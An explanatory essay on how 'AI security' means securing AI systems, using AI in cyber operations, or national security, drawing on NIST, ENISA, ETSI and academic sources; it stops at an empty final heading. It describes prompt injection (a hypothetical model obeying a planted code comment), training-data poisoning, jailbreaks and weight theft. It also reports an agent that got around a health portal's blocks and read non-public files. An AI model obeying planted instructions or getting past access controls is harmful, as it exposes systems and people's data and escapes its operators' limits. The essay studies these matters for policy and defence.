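# The different meanings of "AI security" in policy and research

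## Three meanings of "AI security"

Governments, companies and researchers use "AI security" to mean at least three different things: protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack, using AI to break into or defend computer networks, and treating AI as a matter of national security because it may strengthen or endanger a state. Largely different people work on each, against different threats, so a reader who sees the term in a budget, a job advertisement or the name of an institute has to work out which meaning the writer intended. It is an open question whether the shared name causes real confusion or only accompanies political choices that governments would have made under any name.

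Recent US documents use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. "SI security" in a US document from October 2026 therefore means AI security, in one of its senses, and does not refer to a future machine far cleverer than people. Some offices also have new names. A press release by the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, mentions its Super Intelligence Security Center and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, previously known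 as CAISI.

### What each meaning covers

Security scholars call the thing to be protected the *referent object*. Identifying it is the quickest way to tell the meanings of "AI security" apart.

In *securing AI*, the referent object is the AI system: the model, its training data and the software around it. The adversary is a person who wants to make the system misbehave, read its private information, or steal it. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the work is ordinary computer security, because AI systems are information systems and have the usual weaknesses. It also lists attacks that exploit the way a model learns and responds. An attacker can poison a model by planting doctored examples in its training data. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read. Other attacks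 extract private information from the model or disguise an input so that the model misjudges it. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In November 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a draft taxonomy of them for public comment. It sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

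Within this meaning, organisations have different things to protect. A hospital that runs a chatbot worries that a stranger might get it to disclose a patient's records. The company that trained the underlying model worries about theft of the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues put both concerns on one list, which includes outsiders' attempts to alter a system's behaviour, model theft, accidental leakage and unauthorised release. These threats call for different defences, since a filter that catches malicious prompts does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive.

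In *AI for cyber operations*, AI is the tool, and the thing to be secured is a computer network, which may contain no AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two cases from that year. In February, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign, and got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. In the June case, attackers built a malware laboratory where several AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, searched security research for new techniques, matched them to known frameworks, tried them against different security products in test environments and reported the results.

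Leave out the purpose, and the June laboratory could belong to a security company. This is why AI for cyber operations divides into attack and defence, and why the division is hard to draw around a tool. Defenders use AI to analyse network traffic and to find vulnerabilities in source code, and GAO notes that they have used AI of various kinds for decades. Attackers look for the same vulnerabilities. The people who do the work are security analysts, testers whom companies hire to break in, criminals, and the hackers of armies and intelligence services. (Those last would say that their attacks protect a country. At that point the talk has moved on to national security.)

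In the remaining meaning, *AI as a national-security stake*, the referent object is a state: its people, its territory and its position among other states. Officials, diplomats, intelligence analysts and military planners do the work, using legal and financial tools such as export controls, subsidies, military purchasing and limits on what a company may release. For example, the US government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race and that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will "reap the economic and security rewards". It presents the export of American chips, models and standards to allies as part of the plan. The site treats AI as a national asset, and "security" in this sense has little to do with protecting computer systems.

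A state can also regard AI as a danger to contain. In October 2026 NIST and NSA joined CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, in publishing voluntary guidance for companies that train highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers what to do when an agent acts outside its instructions, and one of its ten practices is to notify the government. Voluntary guidance is weak evidence of how a state weighs this danger, but it does show that NSA, an intelligence agency, is concerned about the behaviour of a domestic company's model even when no rival state is involved. An official who sees AI as an asset wants more of it, sooner and in friendly hands, while one who sees it as a danger wants inspection and perhaps delay. Both can call their policy AI security, and the same official may hold both views.

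| Meaning | What needs protection | Against whom | Who does the work | With what tools | Where it divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | Models, their data and the systems around them | People who manipulate, spy on or steal them | Security engineers; researchers in adversarial machine learning | Access controls, input filters, test attacks, checks on suppliers | Systems in use / developers' model weights |
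| AI for cyber operations | Computer networks, with or without AI in them | Criminals and state hackers, with or without AI | Security analysts, hired testers, military and intelligence hackers | Models that find flaws, sort alerts, or write phishing messages and malware | Attack / defence |
| AI as a national-security stake | A state, its people and its position | Rival states, armed groups and, on some accounts, AI systems themselves | Officials, diplomats, intelligence analysts, military planners | Export controls, subsidies, military purchasing, limits on release | Asset to hold / danger to contain |

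### One model under all three descriptions

Suppose a company trains a model called Ferret, which reads source code and finds flaws that an intruder could exploit. Banks, hospitals and software firms pay to use it.

A criminal hides a back door in a widely used program and adds a comment to the code, saying that the file has passed review and instructing Ferret not to report on it. Ferret obeys and reports nothing. Another attacker might have put doctored examples into Ferret's training data a year earlier, so that the model never learned to recognise that kind of back door. A third attacker breaks into the company and copies the model's weights. All of these are failures to secure AI, and the company's engineers are responsible for preventing them.

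Now suppose the engineers succeed completely, and nobody can fool or steal Ferret. A gang with an invented company name and a valid credit card subscribes, points Ferret at the software behind a bank's login page, and receives a list of flaws. The bank also subscribes and receives the same list. The outcome depends on whether the bank can repair its software before the gang can write an attack. How well the company protected Ferret makes no difference. AI for cyber operations covers this contest between the bank and the gang.

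The defence ministry then wants Ferret for its own hackers and wants to keep it from foreign armies. The agency that oversees the power grid wants the company to hold back the next version until the grid's operators have patched their systems. The trade ministry drafts a ban on sales abroad. These officials all treat Ferret as a matter of national security, although the defence ministry sees it mainly as an asset and the grid agency sees it mainly as a danger.

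People can disagree about whether Ferret is secure without any of them being wrong, because they mean different things by "secure". An engineer can say yes because it resists tampering, while a banker can say no because criminals can rent it. A minister's answer will depend on which country the minister serves.

A single decision can also improve AI security in one sense and weaken it in another. If the company publishes Ferret's weights, defenders everywhere can run the model for free, and outside researchers can study its weaknesses. Attackers can also run it on their own machines, where the company cannot cut off their access. Publication also removes any need to steal the weights and makes a ban on sales abroad pointless.

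### NIST's draft: Secure, Defend and Thwart

NIST has tried to organise part of this field for organisations that run security programmes. On 16 December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft builds on NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary catalogue of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, from governance through detection to recovery. It sets out what AI changes for these outcomes under three headings, called Focus Areas.

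*Secure* means protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses in its operations, along with their supply chains and the other systems and data they depend on. Examples include systems that forecast demand for restaurants, set premiums for insurers and balance loads on power grids. Megas and colleagues explain that such systems need separate treatment because their vulnerabilities depend more on context than those of other software, and are harder to predict and diagnose. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them difficult to remove even after they are found.

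*Defend* covers an organisation's use of AI to protect itself. AI can pick out the serious alerts from a large volume and suggest what to do during an attack. Some security teams are trying out groups of AI agents that look for attacks and act against them while checking one another. *Thwart* covers attackers' use of AI. Megas and colleagues name three things that set AI-enabled attacks apart: their speed and scale, how easily an adversary can launch them, and the "dynamic and optimized nature of AI". The recommended response is resilience, which doesn't require the defender to use AI.

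NIST's news release shows the areas as three overlapping circles with "AI-aware cybersecurity" in the middle. An AI tool that monitors for intruders, for example, is itself an AI system, so an organisation that neglects Secure weakens Defend. A security team can also use what it learns about attackers' methods under Thwart to build resilience under Secure. Barbara Cuthill, who helped write the draft, said in the release that "every organization will have to deal with all three."

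The Secure Focus Area corresponds to securing AI. Defend and Thwart are both parts of AI for cyber operations, which the draft splits according to who has the AI. Both are defensive, but in Defend the organisation has the AI, while in Thwart its adversary does. No Focus Area covers using AI to carry out attacks, as the hackers of an intelligence service do.

Megas and colleagues also leave out AI as a national-security stake, since they limit their scope to cybersecurity. A foreign state may well appear under Thwart as the attacker, but the aim is still to protect an organisation and its systems. The omission follows from NIST's job, because the laboratory that issued the draft develops guidelines for federal information other than information related to national security, and the draft's readers are organisations that use or build AI, some of which have no use for guidance on export controls.

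The December text is an early version. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, asking reviewers whether the descriptions of the areas were adequate, and planned a fuller public draft for later that year. The names and boundaries of the areas may therefore change.

The draft's own headings avoid the bare phrase "AI security", but the trade publication ExecutiveGov used it when reporting on the draft, listing the Focus Areas as "AI security", AI-enabled cyber defence and countering AI-enabled cyberattacks. Here the phrase covers only securing AI. This causes no confusion in the article, where the other two areas appear directly below. But someone who brings this narrow meaning to a discussion of national strategy will understand the phrase quite differently from the other speakers.

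### The European divisions

NIST's three areas had a European precedent. In a December 2020 report, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguished three dimensions: cybersecurity for AI, AI to support cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI. These match NIST's Secure, Defend and Thwart almost one for one. Car and Marcelin (2024) used the same three in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, who sit on ENISA's advisory group but do not speak for the agency, repeated them in 2025 and then confined their advice to cybersecurity for AI.

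ENISA has not always used three categories. In a 2023 study, it used two. "AI to harm" combined secure and trustworthy AI with the prevention of its malicious use, and "AI to protect" covered the use of AI in cybersecurity. A poisoned medical model and a phishing campaign written by a chatbot both belong in the first category, because harm comes through AI in both cases. The 2020 scheme separates them, because the AI is attacked in the first case and used to attack in the second. Two categories may be enough for a researcher who asks what AI can do for defenders, but a company deciding whether to repair its model or train its staff to recognise phishing needs three.

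ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, made a similar division based on the role AI plays. According to Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI*, its industry group began with three areas: securing AI from attacks, "mitigating against AI", and using AI to improve security. The group ran for four years, and ETSI (2023) announced that it would become a full technical committee in December 2023. The committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, keeps the three areas and describes AI in them as, respectively, a component that needs defending, the "problem", and part of the "solution".

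ETSI's wording for the "problem" area is broader than ENISA's. ENISA's term, "malicious use", requires a malicious user, whereas ETSI's "mitigating against AI" covers threats from AI systems in general. The ETSI committee's summary of its work also mentions threats to AI systems from other AIs. An agent that does damage without being told to would fit in ETSI's area but have no obvious place in ENISA's.

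The committee has since added a fourth area, the "societal security and safety aspects" of AI, for which it writes guidance on responsible use. Of all the headings in these schemes, this one comes closest to AI as a national-security stake, but it covers the people among whom companies and governments deploy AI rather than the power of one state relative to another. All three bodies, then, give securing AI a place of its own, at least in their main schemes, divide up AI for cyber operations, and leave out the national-security meaning. That is unsurprising given what the bodies are for, but a reader who knows the term only from cybersecurity standards could be unaware that the national-security meaning exists.

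### Overlap and conflation

ETSI's fourth heading puts security and safety side by side, but the relation between the two words is difficult to define. *AI safety* means preventing harm from AI. Some definitions limit it to unintended harm, and others include *misuse*, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Security usually implies an adversary, and the strictest definitions separate the two words by whether the harm is intended. Official names do not reliably follow this distinction. For example, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

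The October 2026 guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes two related ideas that can overlap. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

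A footnote compares a control incident with a *cybersecurity incident* under existing US law, which is an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. Suppose that Ferret, asked to examine one program, breaks into another firm's server to find a missing piece of the code. Ferret is the source of a control incident and the server is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so a company could correctly file a report for each. The agencies also give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, such as an agent that moves machinery or makes payments without authority.

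The contrast between source and target does not fully separate the terms, because the legal definition also counts violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies as cybersecurity incidents. An agent that makes unauthorised payments has quite possibly violated such a policy. Even a large overlap does not make the terms interchangeable, as long as each keeps its own definition.

A broad heading need not confuse anyone either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants, covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These incidents have different causes and will often need different remedies, but an organisation may still want a single point of contact for all of them.

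*Conflation* is the error of treating two meanings as one, so that a claim true of the first is mistaken for a claim about the second. An example is "The government has doubled its spending on AI security, so hospital chatbots are now harder to hijack." If the money bought AI tools that monitor government networks for intruders, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is about AI for cyber operations and the conclusion is about securing AI. A reader can test any argument of this kind by replacing "AI security" with a full description wherever it occurs and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

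An argument based on a real overlap between the meanings still holds when the word "security" is replaced. If a foreign intelligence service steals Ferret's weights, the company has failed to protect its AI, the thieves have gained a tool for breaking into networks, and a rival state has gained an asset. All three describe the same theft, and a writer can explain the cause of each without using the word "security".

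Real cases tend to fall between these meanings. In July 2026 ENISA published recommendations on attacks that use frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026) lists the concerns that ENISA heard from the people it consulted. One was that small firms may need help getting access to the latest models. Another was that EU-based organisations need access to AI models and need to develop their own, and that cybersecurity should therefore be a strategic use for European investment in AI. Both are about AI for cyber operations, but the second also treats AI as an asset for Europe to hold.

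This is not in itself conflation, but the step from using a model to owning one needs a further premise, such as that foreign suppliers might withhold or withdraw their models. ENISA itself expected that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, might match the abilities of frontier models within 9 to 12 months. If so, a European defender who lost access to a foreign supplier's newest model would be about a year behind. That is a long time when attackers already have the newer model, but much less time than it would take to build a European industry.

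## The case for separate, strict definitions

If "AI security" had one narrow meaning, writers would not have to explain what they mean by it each time. The usual proposal is to reserve the phrase for protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. Accidents would then belong to AI safety. Cyberattacks that use AI, and the policies of states that want AI or fear it, would need other names.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), of Ohio State University, argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* for a strict line between the two terms. They say engineers and policymakers often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. One of their examples is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which treats stopping people from using AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. They attribute this to the fields' histories. Work on AI safety began to take shape in the mid-2000s out of fear of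 very powerful future machines, and "safety" broadly meant protecting humanity from them. Computer security had developed separately, and the two communities still lacked common definitions when Qi and colleagues compared them in 2024.

### Intent as the dividing line

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read protected information), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (it works when its users need it).

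On this account, a security problem requires an *asset*, an *adversary* and a *vulnerability*. The asset is something of value, such as the model, its training data, the computers it runs on or the job it does. The adversary is a person or group who means harm, such as a criminal, a state's hacker or an employee. The vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can exploit. Suppose someone slips doctored examples into the training data of Ferret, the imaginary model that looks for flaws in code, so that it overlooks a particular back door. The asset is the model, the adversary is whoever doctored the examples, and the vulnerability is a collection process that accepts code from strangers without checking it.

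If a tired contractor mislabels the same examples by mistake instead, Ferret ends up with the same blind spot, but by these definitions it has a safety problem. The distinction affects how the company should respond. To guard against a contractor's mistakes, it can have a second person check a random sample of the labels and estimate the error rate. An attacker may need only a few well-chosen examples, which a random sample will probably miss, so the company also has to control who can contribute data.

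### The checksum and the secret key

Lin and colleagues illustrate the point with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum S = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public method called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). Bob receives *m′*, which may differ from *m*, and compares CRC(*m′*) with S. If the two differ, he knows that the line has corrupted something.

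A much cruder checksum, the last digit of the sum of the message's digits, shows how this works and how it fails. If Alice sends the amount 4127, its digits add up to 14, so she sends a 4 with it. If noise turns the amount into 4137, Bob's sum is 15, so he gets a 5 instead of a 4 and asks her to send it again. But suppose that Eve controls the line and wants Bob to read 9127. Its digits add up to 19, so she replaces Alice's 4 with a 9, and Bob's check passes. A real CRC catches noise far better, but it also fails against Eve, because the method is public and she can apply it to her own message.

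Alice therefore switches to a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob have. Bob checks the message by computing MAC(*m′*, *k*) and comparing it with the code he received. To forge a message, Eve would need its code under *k*, and without the key she can do little better than guess. If the code is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. The check also detects noise, because a randomly altered message almost never matches its code.

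People still use checksums because they take little computation and need no key. A message authentication code works only if Alice and Bob share a secret key and protect it, and that effort is wasted on a line Eve can't reach. Related codes also let Bob repair a garbled message, whereas with an authentication code he can only reject it.

The right tool for Alice depends on whether she expects noise or an attacker on the line, and so does the evidence that the tool works. Even if she sent a billion messages through thunderstorms without one undetected error, she wouldn't learn whether the tool could detect tampering by Eve. Similarly, a hospital that tests a diagnostic model on many ordinary X-rays learns how often the model errs on ordinary X-rays, but not how it handles images that an attacker has altered, because the attacker searches for the rare images on which it fails.

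Even the term "attacker" is too vague for an engineer. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything about a model, including its weights, from those who know only part of it and those who can only send inputs and read the outputs. A defence that works against the last group may fail against someone who has the weights.

The message example is misleading in one respect, because the security tool also solves the safety problem for messages, which is often not the case for AI. Securing every server in a hospital does not make its diagnostic model less biased, and Lin and colleagues themselves describe a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias. They also warn that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

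This counts against a stronger version of the argument. Tallam defines AI security in nearly the same way, as the protection of data, models and pipelines from manipulation and unauthorised access, and wants it to have priority because attackers can undo the safety measures of a poorly protected system. They can. But a well-protected model that gives wrong diagnoses does harm from the day the hospital switches it on, with or without an attacker, and so it's hard to see why its accuracy should wait. (Tallam's affiliations include a security company, Sentinel.AI, which stands to gain if security comes first.)

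### The benefits, and the evidence for them

Lin and colleagues expect strict definitions to help researchers choose methods. Safety researchers would test reliability and work on a system's goals, while security researchers would model attackers and use cryptographic defences. Funding agencies and foundations could see how much they spend on preventing accidents and how much on preventing attacks. Lawmakers could write safety rules that require testing before release, and security rules that require cybersecurity standards and a plan for incidents. Lin and colleagues also hope for easier collaboration between disciplines and more public trust. They argue for these benefits but don't measure them, and they give no example of a law or research programme that failed because somebody confused safety with security.

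In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European corporation and comments on EU rules reports that regulators often treat safety and security as one category. As a result, they may treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter when its purpose is to keep people from harm. The lawyer places the core security duties of the EU's AI Act in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and classes Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and human oversight, as safety provisions. In the lawyer's view, companies cannot meet Articles 13 and 14 properly without research into how models reach their decisions. The post draws on one person's experience, and the lawyer invites correction and concedes that new definitions might add to the confusion or encourage teams to stop talking to each other. One reader replied that the value of a better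 boundary between the words was still unclear.

### Reporting flaws and attacks

Better evidence comes from the schemes for reporting software flaws and AI incidents. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) asks whether either kind of scheme can handle attacks on AI systems, and calls the attempt "doomed to fail".

The model for software is CVE, a public database of known vulnerabilities that dates from 1999. Someone who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker in private. The maker has an agreed period to fix it, and then the report becomes public. This procedure relies on facts about software that are often untrue of AI:

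- A software flaw usually belongs to a particular program. But an attacker can fool almost any model with carefully altered inputs, so an entry recording that a given model has this weakness adds little. Bieringer and colleagues would rather record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.
- The maker can usually fix the program. Many weaknesses of AI models have no reliable fix, so the waiting period has no natural end.
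- Other people can inspect the faulty code. Companies often keep their models and data secret, and then outsiders cannot reproduce the attack.
- With AI, the seriousness of an error depends heavily on where the model is in use. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car and nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

General AI incident reporting schemes have the opposite defect. Bieringer and colleagues examined an OECD format that draft standards for AI incident reporting build on. Its 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed and how, but none records information about the attacker or what the attacker was able to do. This kind of reporting also doesn't collect what a company would need to warn other defenders quietly before more attackers find out.

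A later version of the paper compares nine databases as they stood in June 2025. Only one covered AI security alone. Six included cases of what the paper calls "offensive AI usage", where someone uses AI to attack a system or harm a person, which it says is not AI security. Anyone counting entries to find out how often attackers target AI systems would first have to remove these cases.

The paper argues from known differences between software and AI. Nobody had run the rival schemes side by side, and "doomed" may be too strong, since several of the paper's remedies reuse existing documents or ask for more detail than CVE does. Its more ambitious proposal is an independent body that would receive reports and check them, if necessary by confirming that the same attack works on a substitute for the secret model. Even if "doomed" is too strong, a form without a field for the attacker loses information,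 whatever its designers think about terminology. That loss is a practical effect of the distinction, and it is more concrete than anything in Lin and colleagues' paper.

Bieringer and colleagues also report two difficulties with sorting cases strictly. First, practitioners seem to record a model as leaked whether a thief copied the file that contains it or queried it many times and trained a copy on the answers. The asset and the adversary are the same, but the vulnerability is different, and limits on queries do not protect the file. According to the paper, recording both thefts the same way may not matter in practice yet. Second, investigators often cannot establish the cause. Poisoning that affects one part of the training data is particularly hard to tell from an innocent fault. Ferret's owners might never learn whether to blame an attacker or the contractor, so a reporting scheme that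 sorts by intent would need an "unknown" category.

### Misuse without an attack

The gang that rents Ferret with a valid credit card is a harder case, because everyone knows the cause of the harm. Nobody has altered, stolen or tricked Ferret, or attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so its security, in the strict sense, is intact. But the harm is not clearly a safety issue either, because the gang intended it, the company did not, and Lin and colleagues' definition leaves open whose intentions count.

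The paper is not consistent about such cases. It defines AI security as covering attacks on an AI system, but elsewhere it lists deliberate misuse among the threats to security, and it counts preventing people from using chatbots to produce disinformation or malicious code as part of chatbot security. Its main example of misuse in a security context is a person who uses prompt injection to get past a model's safety filters. That fits the definition, since the person attacks the filters. But another person might get the same malicious code from a model without filters, or by making the request sound innocent, and under the definition that would not be a breach of AI security.

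A defender of strict definitions can accept this result and treat *misuse* as a separate category. This has a practical advantage, because the company has to deal with the gang by checking who its customers are, monitoring what they do and cutting off the gang's access. Protecting the weights or testing Ferret for accidental errors would not help. But the strict meaning then excludes much of what people now call AI security. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes plans to find flaws in government software with frontier models, to defend against AI-powered attacks and, partly through legislation, to deal with loss of control, and hardly any of this would count as securing AI.

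### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent intruded into a computer system, apparently with no criminal involved. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), researchers at OpenAI had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks", read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

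Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found that it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

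In the breach of the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the asset was the server with its non-public files, and the vulnerability was that the server accepted commands from strangers. It is less clear whether there was an adversary. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* calls the breach the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. If only people can have the intentions that make someone an adversary, then nobody attacked the portal and the breach was an accident.

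That would be an odd description of a break-in, and the message example suggests why. Eve defeats the checksum because she can see it and work around it, and her malice doesn't affect whether this works. The agent also tried another way in when it was blocked, which noise on a line never does. So Services Australia needs the same defences against it as against a human hacker, who could have used the same flaw. Eve is both malicious and able to adapt, and the difference hardly mattered when only people could adapt. Lin and colleagues draw their line at malice, but the choice of tool seems to depend at least as much on whether the opponent adapts.

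The breach was therefore a security failure for the agency but a safety failure for OpenAI. OpenAI's model caused harm that no one had asked for, and no outsider had tampered with it. Better protection of the weights would not have helped, but stricter limits on what the agent could reach from OpenAI's network might have. Setting such limits is a security engineer's job, so a safety failure can have a security remedy.

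The event was therefore both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, and the October 2026 guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA would also allow both labels. Under the strict definition, however, it was not an AI security failure for anyone, because the AI system was never the target.

The people involved described the breach in terms of both safety and security. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity", a safety term. In September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". Its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes "a new kind of cyber incident" and promises work on AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional", which sets aside the question of intent. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*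 page lists the breach as an AI incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Australia's official review recommended that the government consider mandatory "AI safety reporting", which would cover cyber incidents caused by agents.

The label can explain only a small part of the slow response, if any. The Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public about cybersecurity. But Information Age reports the same delay for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, whose remit plainly covered the breach. OpenAI's security team had also documented the incident by 12 August, four weeks before the company sent the email.

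Definitions will matter more once reporting is compulsory. Muncaster reports a similar point about the British plans from Carla Baker, who works on UK policy for the security company Palo Alto Networks. She said the success of a mandatory regime will depend partly on how it defines an "incident". If Australia's rules covered only incidents involving a malicious attacker, a company in OpenAI's position could decide that it had nothing to report.

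### Intent does not separate the three meanings

Even if everyone used "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, "AI security" would still be ambiguous. The person who poisons Ferret, the gang that rents it and the foreign army that wants it all act deliberately, and NIST's Secure, Defend and Thwart would all count as security. At the September press conference, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the Medicare agent. If one had been, the breach would have been a matter of national security and an intentional attack that used AI against an ordinary server.

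A strict definition has to name what needs protection as well as who threatens it. Lin and colleagues' definition singles out securing AI by specifying the asset, with the words "on its data, algorithms, or operations". Someone who remembers only the rule about intent misses this part of the definition.

National security is hard to fit into these definitions. A minister may worry less about stolen weights than about the country losing its lead over its rivals, which can happen without any theft, for instance if a rival trains a better model. In that case nobody has attacked an AI system and no system has malfunctioned, so neither definition applies, although many officials would call it a matter of AI security.

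## The case for treating the meanings together

A year before Lin and colleagues argued for strict definitions, another group of researchers drew nearly the same line between safety and security and recommended managing the two together. The two groups differ mainly over what to do where safety and security meet. If one kind of failure causes the other, and different people are responsible for each, someone has to track how the two are connected. NIST raises a similar concern about securing AI and AI for cyber operations, which it draws as overlapping circles.

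### An early argument for joint management

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe safety work as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security work as protecting the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. They want every plan for managing AI's risks to state both aims, whatever the plan is called, but they don't propose a merged term.

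Otherwise, they argue, one aim can drop out unnoticed. Suppose academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume the phrase includes attacks. Officials from a field where safety means accidents may then write rules about accidents alone. Something similar happened with medical devices in the US. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

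This is firmer evidence than Lin and colleagues offer, because actual rules missed a real danger. But it supports strict definitions about as well as it supports joint management. Regulators closed the gap by adding a cybersecurity requirement, which someone using a strict definition would have asked for from the start.

Qi and colleagues also argue that safety often depends on security. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which stops people who ask plainly and give up when refused. A determined person tries a *jailbreak*, an input designed to get past the refusals. The refusals are a safety measure, but protecting them from jailbreaks is security work. Qi and colleagues thought that developers were neglecting this security work. In a 2023 technical report by Meta on a language model, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of the five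 referred to the security of AI.

The two can be managed together without being tested together. For example, developers can hide a *watermark* in the text or images a model produces so that software can recognise them as artificial. This helps with honest users, who have no reason to remove the mark, but someone who wants to deceive can reword the text until the mark is gone. Qi and colleagues say that policymakers confuse the two cases, writing laws that suit honest users and expecting those laws to stop deceivers too.

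Since 2024, companies and regulators have put both aims into the same documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 11 of them include the protection of model weights. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR (2025), commits its signatories to a single "Safety and Security Framework", a title that names both aims, as Qi and colleagues asked. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 uses the heading "critical safety incident", which mentions only safety, but the definition under it explicitly includes theft and malicious alteration of the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

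The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also uses "safety" broadly enough to include deliberate misuse, and Lin and colleagues criticised it for this. A month later, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported the opposite worry from Chris Sestito, founder of HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. He warned that overly rigid definitions could backfire, giving the example of people who put one problem "on the bias side" and another "on the content side". Both usually count as safety, so his warning is about divisions within safety and has little bearing on whether to separate, say, stolen weights from export controls. Axios also reports that experts agree "AI security" means protecting models from external threats, but both people quoted in the article work for security companies, and ministers might have been less ready to agree.

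### From stolen weights to a national loss

A theft of Ferret's weights falls under all three meanings, but its harms occur one after another. At first the thief has only a copy, and nobody outside the company has been harmed.

The consequences of stealing a model's weights depend on how easily the thief can use them. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) explains that they embody the data, the researchers' improvements and the computing power that made the model expensive. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running one costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

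The theft then becomes a threat to networks, because the owner can't monitor or cut off a copy on the thief's computers. If the thief works for a foreign state, the owner's country also loses some of any lead the model gave it. The owner can't recall the copy, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

The middle step is weaker than it looks, because attackers can already do a lot with models they haven't stolen. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, describes a theft of data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, in which AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes other people who abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company observed this abuse, which it could hardly have done if they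 had been running stolen copies.

Unlike a criminal who pays for access, a thief can therefore use a model without anyone monitoring it, and may get one that the company doesn't rent out. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should begin by protecting such internal models better. Some of these models have no safeguards, and researchers study others that they have purposely trained to misbehave.

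### How well developers protect their weights

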